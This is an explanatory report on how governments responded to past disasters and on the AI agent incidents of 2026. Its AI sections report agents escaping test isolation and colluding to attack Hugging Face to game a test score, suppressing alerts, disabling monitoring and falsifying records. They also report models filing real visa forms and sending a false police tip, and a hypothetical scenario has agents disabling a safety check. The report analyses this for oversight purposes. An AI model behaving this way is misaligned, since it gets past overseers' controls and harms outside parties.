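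The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

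The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had done so, and cleared it to fly again 20 months later. Crash investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, and committees in both houses of Congress examined what had gone wrong. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department thought the delegation system was basically effective, while the House committee's staff thought it had weakened the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

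Congress had expanded delegation in a law signed about three weeks before the first crash, and it partly reversed that expansion in December 2020. The FAA now had to approve the individual employees who acted for it, and it could not delegate checks on critical new features until it had reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back its bolts. The 2020 law dealt mainly with design, so the accident is little evidence of whether that law worked, but it suggested that the FAA was supervising Boeing's factories poorly.

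### Drug approval after thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children around the world were born with missing or malformed limbs and other defects. The drug was not approved for sale in the United States at the time. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the thalidomide application incomplete, partly because of reports that the drug damaged nerves.

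Doctors still gave thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans in what the company called trials, and the FDA eventually counted 17 affected children in the country. Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over high prices. His bill was losing support when the Washington Post reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a revised version within three months.

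The new law dropped most of what Kefauver wanted on prices. It required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug went on sale, and consent from most patients in trials. Both requirements addressed problems that the thalidomide case had exposed. But the law's most important provision made companies prove with controlled studies that their drugs were effective. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so Congress was using a safety scandal to solve a different problem. That problem was real, and the FDA later took hundreds of older drugs off the market because nobody could show that they worked.

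In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen from about 41 before the law to about 16 after it, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. His argument resembles the one that Three Mile Island ended reactor orders and has a similar weakness, because introductions had started falling before 1962. Stricter rules probably account for part of the drop.

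### Where the pattern breaks

| Case | Who investigated | What stopped, and for how long | What happened to the regulator | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A presidential commission, the NRC and Congress | New licenses, for 11 months (low power) or 17 (full power) | Survived, with a stronger chairman | $1–2 billion for the plant, by the first estimate |
| Fukushima | Parliament, the government, the owner and a private group | Every reactor by May 2012, most of them for years | Replaced in 2012 | About ¥23 trillion |
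| Deepwater Horizon | A presidential commission and federal agencies | New deepwater drilling, for 4½ months on paper and 9 in practice | Split into three | More than $65 billion for BP |
| 737 MAX | Crash investigators, expert panels and Congress | One aircraft model, for 20 months | Survived, with limits on delegation | More than $20 billion for Boeing |
| Thalidomide | A Senate subcommittee already studying drug prices | Nothing, since the drug was not yet on sale in the US | Survived, with much more power | Possibly fewer new drugs |

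The costs in the table are not comparable, since some cover damage from the accident and others cover the response.

Multiple investigations seem to be normal after a disaster. Governments often reorganize the regulator before the main inquiry has reported, as in Japan and the offshore case. The United States waited for the Kemeny Commission's report in 1979, but Carter then declined its advice to replace the five-member NRC.

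Halts vary much more. The NRC and the Interior Department mainly stopped new activity, which cost less and caused less disruption than closing what was already running. The FAA grounded planes in service, but every MAX had the same software and airlines could use other models. Japan gave up nearly all of its nuclear power, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Public distrust explains that decision better than ease of replacement does. The halts also tended to last longer than officials or companies first suggested. Carter wanted the licensing pause over within six months, and Boeing expected to have the MAX flying again in 2019.

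Governments rarely replaced a regulator outright in this small group of cases. The thalidomide case differs most clearly from the others, because Congress strengthened the FDA after one of its reviewers had been right about the drug. There was also no consistent move toward or away from self-regulation. Utilities created INPO after Three Mile Island and oil companies created a weaker imitation of it, but Congress gave Boeing's employees less authority.

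The harm a disaster causes is a poor predictor of how much reform follows. The Three Mile Island accident had no detectable health effects but led to many new requirements, while the largest offshore oil spill in American history did not lead to a major drilling safety law.

### Three theories of reform

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events," sudden disasters that draw public and official attention to a problem at the same time. *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His theory predicts that a disaster will move a problem up the political agenda, and that new policy is more likely if an organized group is ready to press for a solution. In a later book, summarized in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, he adds that governments learn by accumulating experience from earlier disasters.

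Thalidomide fits the first part of Birkland's theory well, since Kefauver already had a bill. The 737 MAX fits the second, because the FAA acted decisively only after another crash with the same apparent cause. Deepwater Horizon is harder to explain, because Congress did little about drilling safety even though the spill was on television for months and environmental groups were well organized. Birkland could answer that the oil industry was organized too, or that attention creates only an opportunity for reform. Both answers are reasonable, but they make it hard to predict which disasters will bring new laws.

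Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start from the long periods when policy hardly changes. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book on American politics, they describe how an industry and friendly officials come to control a policy while the public thinks well of it. This control can collapse quickly when the policy's public image worsens and opponents find another court, committee or level of government that will listen. Nuclear power is the book's main example. In their theory, policy changes in bursts, but an accident does not have to cause them.

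The American nuclear record supports this better than it supports a story that begins in March 1979. Opponents won the Calvert Cliffs case in 1971, and Congress abolished its industry-friendly nuclear committee in 1977. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, measured how long the AEC and the NRC took to review applications:

| Type of license | Decided before the Calvert Cliffs ruling | Under review at the time of the ruling | Filed after the ruling |
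|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | 14 months | 40 months | 33 months |
| Operating license | 21 months | 46 months | Longer still during the 1970s |

Reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot explain all of the increase. Benson also describes Linda Cohen's 1979 study of outside groups' objections in construction permit hearings. Hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections, but cases with an objection about accident safety still took about 11 months longer. Baumgartner and Jones might say that opponents had found a forum where they could cause delays even when they lost. Cohen thought these cases took longer mainly because NRC staff were themselves unsure about safety.

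Japan also fits the theory. A close group of officials, companies and academics kept control of nuclear policy through several smaller accidents and scandals, then lost it after 2011. But an observer in 2010 could not have used the theory to predict that this arrangement was about to collapse, and without the tsunami it might have lasted for decades.

In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) try to explain what kind of change follows oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. They find responses ranging from cosmetic gestures to rebuilt institutions and tighter standards. Balleisen had earlier listed conditions that favor significant reform: officials have already invested in a stalled proposal, the harm is severe, there are clear victims and villains, people feel the same could happen to them, and one crisis follows another.

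This list is more useful for raising questions than for making predictions. A stalled proposal helped in the thalidomide case and with the offshore safety rule, but the MAX reforms partly reversed what Congress had just done. The sense that the same thing could happen at home helps explain why American parents cared about a drug that had mostly harmed children abroad. But no one has settled how much each condition matters, so the list can be made to fit almost any outcome. Balleisen also warned that reform often takes a decade or more. The combined reactor license was adopted ten years after Three Mile Island, but the main laws in the Japanese, MAX and thalidomide cases took less than two years.

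*Policy Shock* also recommends permanent investigative agencies, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes but does not regulate airlines. Such an agency has staff and methods ready before an accident and no licensing decisions of its own to defend. The NRC rejected Brookhaven's proposal, which was a weaker version of this idea. But a permanent investigator cannot force anyone to act, and having one did not prevent the second MAX crash.

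### Accidents that changed little

All the cases in the table led to reform, which is why people write about them. In the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that some change usually followed the crises they studied. They suggest that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced little significant regulation. They also note that reform can come without a crisis, as with the 1990 American program to reduce acid rain.

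As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of 100 serious accidents lead to major reform, and that officials had a stalled proposal ready in 18 of those 20 cases. A researcher who studied only those 20 accidents would think such proposals were almost decisive. But suppose that 60 of the other 80 accidents also had a stalled proposal. Then 18 of the 78 accidents with a proposal led to reform, or 23 percent, compared with 2 of the 22 without one, or 9 percent. A proposal still helps, but most accidents with one don't lead to major reform.

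One neglected accident happened at Fermi 1, an experimental breeder reactor on Lake Erie whose construction the AEC had approved in 1956. On October 5, 1966, a loose metal plate, a late addition meant to make the reactor safer, blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. No presidential commission investigated, the AEC did not pause licensing, and utilities ordered more reactors in 1967 than in any previous year. Fermi 1 ran again in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

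Baumgartner and Jones have a good explanation for the different reactions in 1966 and 1979. In 1966, nuclear power still had a favorable public image and a protective committee in Congress. But the accidents also differed. Fermi 1 was a small experimental plant, its accident harmed no one, and no governor had to decide whether to tell families to leave. A fair test of the explanation would need many more accidents of both kinds, including ones that almost nobody outside the industry heard about.

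## How governments and AI companies responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models under test broke into other organizations' computers, filed forms on a government website and sent a false tip to a police department, all without being instructed to. The known harm was small, and the incidents resemble the one at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977 more than a meltdown. A valve stuck at Davis-Besse without damaging any fuel, and the nuclear industry failed to pass on the warning. The 2026 incidents are also a first chance to observe how governments and companies react when AI systems cause trouble outside the laboratory.

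By June, the federal government had begun de facto licensing of AI models, controlling their release even though no American law at the time required a license.

### Control over releases before July

In June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It set up a "voluntary framework" under which companies would let the government examine frontier models up to 30 days before release. An article in Just Security notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing, and argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute.

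The government soon found another way to stop a release. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare. On June 26 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited access under pressure from the administration.

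*What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, concluded that the voluntary program was really involuntary. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration quoted by PYMNTS, said the government had hired no experts and done no preparation, and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

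The Atomic Energy Commission of the 1950s also judged applications one by one, but it had a statute, an outside advisory committee and a formal application process. In the summer of 2026, AI companies had no published requirements to consult for what they had to prove.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first major incident happened during internal testing, where controls on releases did not apply. On July 8 OpenAI began an experiment to measure how well its models could break into software. The company launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that use a model and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it had reduced the models' usual safeguards to test their full abilities.

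OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

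Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but still joined in. The investigators also believe that OpenAI had never put in place the check the agents were trying to get around.

The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the company's technical account. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

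There had been earlier signs of trouble. Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents in training had been using unauthorized message boards since May. On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had suspended internal access to another long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI understood the importance of the message boards before July. The Kemeny Commission could answer that kind of question about Davis-Besse by reading memos and questioning the engineers who wrote them.

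GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series whose release the government had limited in June, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the agents' activity, and an internal OpenAI model also took part. Tighter release controls could not have prevented this, since both models were running in OpenAI's own experiment.

### Anthropic's cases and late disclosures

After the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that the Claude models had received internet access by mistake. Unlike OpenAI's models, they had not escaped from isolation.

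By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In its assessment that month, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no sign in the four cases that they had tried to conceal anything.

Anthropic's search covered a known number of runs, so the rate of incidents can be calculated, which the Kemeny Commission could never do for the missed warnings it examined. Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, or about 21 per million. This rate includes only the cases the search caught, and applies to only one kind of test.

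In October Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was assigned to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

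Other disclosures were also late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

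### The companies' pauses

Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped research work in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then resumed it in stages. On August 18, the company disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

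OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune (2026). It had also found evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy required it to pause development. Having a rule in advance was an advantage over the NRC, which had nothing like it in 1979 and improvised its licensing pause. But OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether Astra had reached the threshold, and decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

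OpenAI also conceded in its August announcement that it had not been monitoring all training and testing in which models used tools. It now required such monitoring for its more capable models, which took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The system was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff could not rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they were to pause the work.

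In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By September 2, after an incident in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, it had paused some training as well. Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously, and that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. They may have acted partly to impress investors, though a company with only that aim could have chosen something cheaper than pausing training. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, 北京商报 reported.

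OpenAI's August safeguards partly failed about a month after they were made public. On September 20, an agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it 3 minutes later. The company stopped that training run. On September 25, it announced that it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools.

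OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the safety case assumed the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it. The safety case was a better argument than the circular reasoning that had exempted the two valves at TMI-2 from strict review.

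OpenAI's September pause ended on October 1. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running during it, much as most licensed reactors had during the NRC's pause. But the NRC took eleven months to issue even a low-power license, while OpenAI resumed its most advanced work in less than two weeks. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company had said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." Kemeny's worry that regulators would simply declare a moratorium's conditions met applies more strongly to a company that sets its own conditions and loses money while it waits.

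OpenAI turned some of what it had learned into standing rules. On September 28, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It admitted that making these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. On November 18, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now takes place offline. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, training stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

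The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. In September a warning took about 18 minutes to reach a person, and in July OpenAI took a week to learn of the break-in. Faster detection therefore matters much more than a faster switch, and the automatic stop is probably the more useful of the two changes.

### The federal response

The White House was reluctant to restrict development. In late September, Trump met with Chinese President Xi Jinping and agreed to share information on AI dangers. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." Days later, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that committed them to four layers of controls and audits.

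In early October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report such incidents to the government.

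One day after that meeting, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. According to Hoefer, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Attacks in which an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving belong in a different category.

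The three agencies also want companies to report near-misses, events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable risk of one. The NRC counts precursors at reactors for a similar reason. The new practices call on companies to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, investigate root causes, and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The list is sensible, and the agencies produced it within three months of OpenAI's announcement. The White House says companies "must" report these incidents, but no federal statute clearly requires them to, so there is no known penalty if they don't.

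### What the law requires companies to report

The binding rules come from a few states and the European Union.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
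| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | "Serious incidents" with the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force, with fines possible since August |

Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the year's breakouts clearly met the narrow definitions in the state laws, which are binding. The United States also has a broader definition, but companies don't have to follow it. Whether the breakouts met the European definition is also doubtful, because it covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission says that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding.

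Timing is another weakness. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened the roughly two months in which Anthropic did not know about the false police tip. A reporting rule also needs a monitoring rule, because otherwise it may favor a company that monitors its models badly and so finds fewer incidents to report.

Europe's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A company that breaks the rules or supplies incomplete information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible had 36 people when the powers took effect on August 2, according to The Next Web.

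OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The company also filed a serious incident report about a hijacked German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission was still in contact with OpenAI but had not announced any enforcement step in that case.

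Criminal law does not fill the gap in the United States. The main federal hacking statute requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acted against its developer's wishes.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older, more general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of misleading the public about its safety practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

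The complaint's most striking allegation is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot judge that without seeing them.

Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of related profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the company and the foundation connected with it. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers. The court orders could matter more than either sum, but a judge would have to decide which safeguards are adequate without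 a technical staff like the NRC's.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published since July. Bonta had cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Candid reports can thus become evidence against the companies that write them, as Hoefer also points out. INPO dealt with a similar problem by keeping its evaluations secret. But withholding information also carries legal risk, since much of the lawsuit concerns what OpenAI allegedly left out.

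### How the investigations compare with the Kemeny Commission

The METR and Redwood study is the most detailed independent account of the July break-in, but it lacks most of what made the Kemeny Commission's inquiry useful.

| | Kemeny Commission | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The president appointed 12 members from outside the NRC and the plant's owner | Three researchers took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models |
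| Scope | The commission interpreted its own task broadly | OpenAI agreed to seven questions and set the dates |
| Power to compel | Sworn testimony | None |
| Access | More than 150 depositions | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning |
| Public report | Published in full, with members' separate views | Published after OpenAI could remove non-public information |
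| Timing | Six-month limit | Published four weeks after the first visit |

The researchers had good access in some respects. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back to fill gaps in their evidence. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They also published five months sooner than the Kemeny Commission's time limit would have required.

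Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Unlike a commission with the power to compel testimony, Wijk and colleagues depended on companies to invite them in. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and editing.

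The study's most important limit is its scope. It covers what the agents did and why, but leaves out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries learned more than the NRC's own investigators because they also asked who had trained the operators and who had ignored the warnings. The equivalent questions for July 2026 are why nobody noticed the attack for a week and what OpenAI's managers knew about the message boards that agents had used since May.

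Official investigators can demand more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that Europe's AI Office can require documents and fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. Those powers mainly cover paperwork and models, whereas the Kemeny Commission could question people under oath. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and could obtain testimony as the case proceeds. But he has to prove wrongdoing by one company, and a settlement could end the case before the evidence becomes public. The Super Intelligence Force, which answers to the president, is designing a channel for reports.

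None of these three bodies has the Kemeny Commission's combination of independence from both industry and government, power to compel testimony, and duty to report publicly by a fixed date. The federal government's decisions also need examination, since it was controlling releases in June while the more dangerous work went on inside the companies. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called voluntary company reports "insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting, with the ability to investigate serious incidents, in place before the next major incident.

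### Warnings handled in time, or on the companies' terms

On a favorable reading, the incidents of 2026 were warnings, and the companies acted on them before anyone suffered serious harm. Two competing companies gave up training time. OpenAI found the September failure in minutes instead of a week, and Anthropic searched for cases that the victims had not noticed. By contrast, Babcock and Wilcox had nine relief valves stick before the TMI-2 accident and did not tell its customers.

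Detection has improved, but more narrowly than it appears. OpenAI was already closely watching the training run in which the September agent was working, and Anthropic took about two months to find the false police tip. The September failure also came after OpenAI had announced stricter isolation. Defense One (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling the July attack "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier incidents of its kind. The company that missed this attack for a week had been warned since May, and it was partly lucky that the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test worked.

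The less favorable reading is that companies still largely decide what the public learns. OpenAI set the limits of the main independent study, Google disclosed its case when a newspaper contacted it, and no reporting law clearly applied to any of the breakouts. The government also kept its own framework for frontier models secret.

The two readings are compatible, but most of the evidence for the first, that the companies handled the warnings well, comes from incidents they chose to describe. The 50 or more incidents that OpenAI allegedly did not disclose would be a much better test, and the California case may bring some of them into court.

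## How an AI licensing system might react to a first serious accident

No U.S. federal statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model, so any prediction of how a licensing system would handle its first serious accident is an inference from reactors, other licensed industries and the AI incidents of 2026.

The most detailed recent proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that developers would have to assess the risks each time a frontier model began training or internal use. The government or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do. A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger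 model to help build the next one, and could not train or deploy models too capable for their safeguards.

### How well the reactor mechanisms fit AI

AI developers already use something like the safety-related label. The leading companies keep lists of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computers, and apply their strictest safeguards to models that cross a threshold. A licensing agency would probably adopt a similar list, and risks outside it would get less attention. The two valves at TMI-2 escaped strict review because each was supposed to make up for the other's failure. A developer could make the same mistake by testing a model lightly because a monitoring system is expected to catch its errors, then testing the monitor lightly because the model has none of the listed capabilities. The comparison is weaker after approval because a model,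 unlike a valve, can become more capable if a customer connects it to new tools.

Generic issues are the closest match. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the models have similar flaws. One is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a web page or document. Researchers described it in 2022, and nobody has a complete remedy. An agency could reasonably license models with this flaw, since otherwise it might license nothing, but each approval would add another system to fix once a remedy was found.

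Shared flaws are also more dangerous in AI, because many customers run exact copies of one model. Suppose ten companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious software failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten have one that year is 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten run the same model and the same fault causes the failures, that chance could be close to 1 in 100.

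Backfits would be easy for some models and impossible for others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer within hours, whereas changing a reactor can mean cutting into finished pipework. But retraining can alter a model's behavior in unrelated tasks, so a careful customer would have to test its own systems again. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. Those developers can offer a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

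Officials would feel some of the same pressure to approve a finished model as a finished reactor, because the owner has already spent the money. But a developer that fails a review can retrain the model or use it internally, while a utility without an operating license could do very little with its plant. A bigger problem is that an AI model may be dangerous before a late review takes place. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. A license that covered only release would be weaker than the old two-step reactor license, which at least required approval before construction. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem by starting at training.

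Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, resemble the NRC's exams for operators. The crew at TMI-2 had scored above the national average on an exam that did not cover the combination of readings they later faced. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. That is evidence that benchmarks can overstate ability. They could overstate safety for the same reason, because a test covers only the situations someone thought to include. Cheating is a problem in both fields. Some operators at TMI-1 cheated on their licensing exams, and OpenAI's agents attacked another company largely to learn how a test was scored.

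### A week without payments

Suppose Congress has passed a licensing law, and the new agency has licensed a model that ten large payment companies use to maintain their software. The agency knew that models of this kind sometimes work around safeguards that block them. It classed this as an open issue common to all frontier models and granted the license while research continued.

One Monday, an automatic check stops an update to the software that settles accounts between banks. At all ten companies, AI agents treat the check as faulty, disable it and install the update, which corrupts the records of who has paid whom. The companies suspend card payments and payroll transfers for a week while their staff rebuild the records. Nobody dies, but millions of people go without wages and many shops close.

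An AI accident could provoke a strong reaction even if nobody died, as TMI-2 did. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and disrupting hospitals, and Congress did not start licensing software. An accident at a licensed company would probably bring more pressure for change, because the public could blame the officials who had approved the model.

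The government could respond in at least three ways.

| Response | After one week | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt new licenses and frontier training, with no condition for ending the halt | The public is reassured, but the flawed model is still in use elsewhere | Companies seek exemptions, and no corrected model can get a license | The government gives in to pressure, or users turn to foreign and downloaded models |
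| Let the same agency order technical fixes | Agents lose permission to change payment software | A new test covers this failure, but other shared flaws remain open | Ordinary failures are rarer, but an unusual one could still go unnoticed |
| Pause new licenses for up to six months during an independent inquiry | The agency orders the same fixes, and investigators secure the records | The inquiry reports on the developer, its customers and the agency, and the pause expires | The agency has made most of the technical changes but resisted losing power |

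An open-ended halt would give officials time to find out what went wrong. It would be most valuable if the next generation of models might be much more dangerous than the one that failed. But this accident came from a model already in use, and the halt could prevent its developer from replacing it with a better one. The halt might also fail in court, as the first ban on deepwater drilling did in 2010, if the government could not justify extending it to every developer.

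The think tank CNAS (2025) uses nuclear power to warn about overreaction. It notes that Germany closed all 17 of its reactors after Fukushima and ended up relying more on Russian fossil fuels. The warning is fair, but Germany had first decided to phase out nuclear power about a decade before the accident, so Fukushima mainly sped up that policy.

Technical fixes could begin within days. The NRC's record after 1979 suggests they would make ordinary failures rarer, and they would probably prevent another payment failure of exactly this kind. They would be less likely to reveal why the agency had tolerated the open issue. Officials investigating a license their own agency had issued might blame the payment companies for giving AI agents too much freedom, as the NRC's investigators blamed the operators. They might be partly right, but outside investigators would also ask who had warned the agency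 and what it had done about the warnings.

The third response depends on its timetable. The Kemeny Commission finished in about six months, but the NRC took another seven to issue its Action Plan. An AI agency would probably not finish its new rules before a six-month pause expired, so it would need interim conditions for new licenses. Congress might also ignore the inquiry's advice on the agency, as it largely did in 1979 and 1980.

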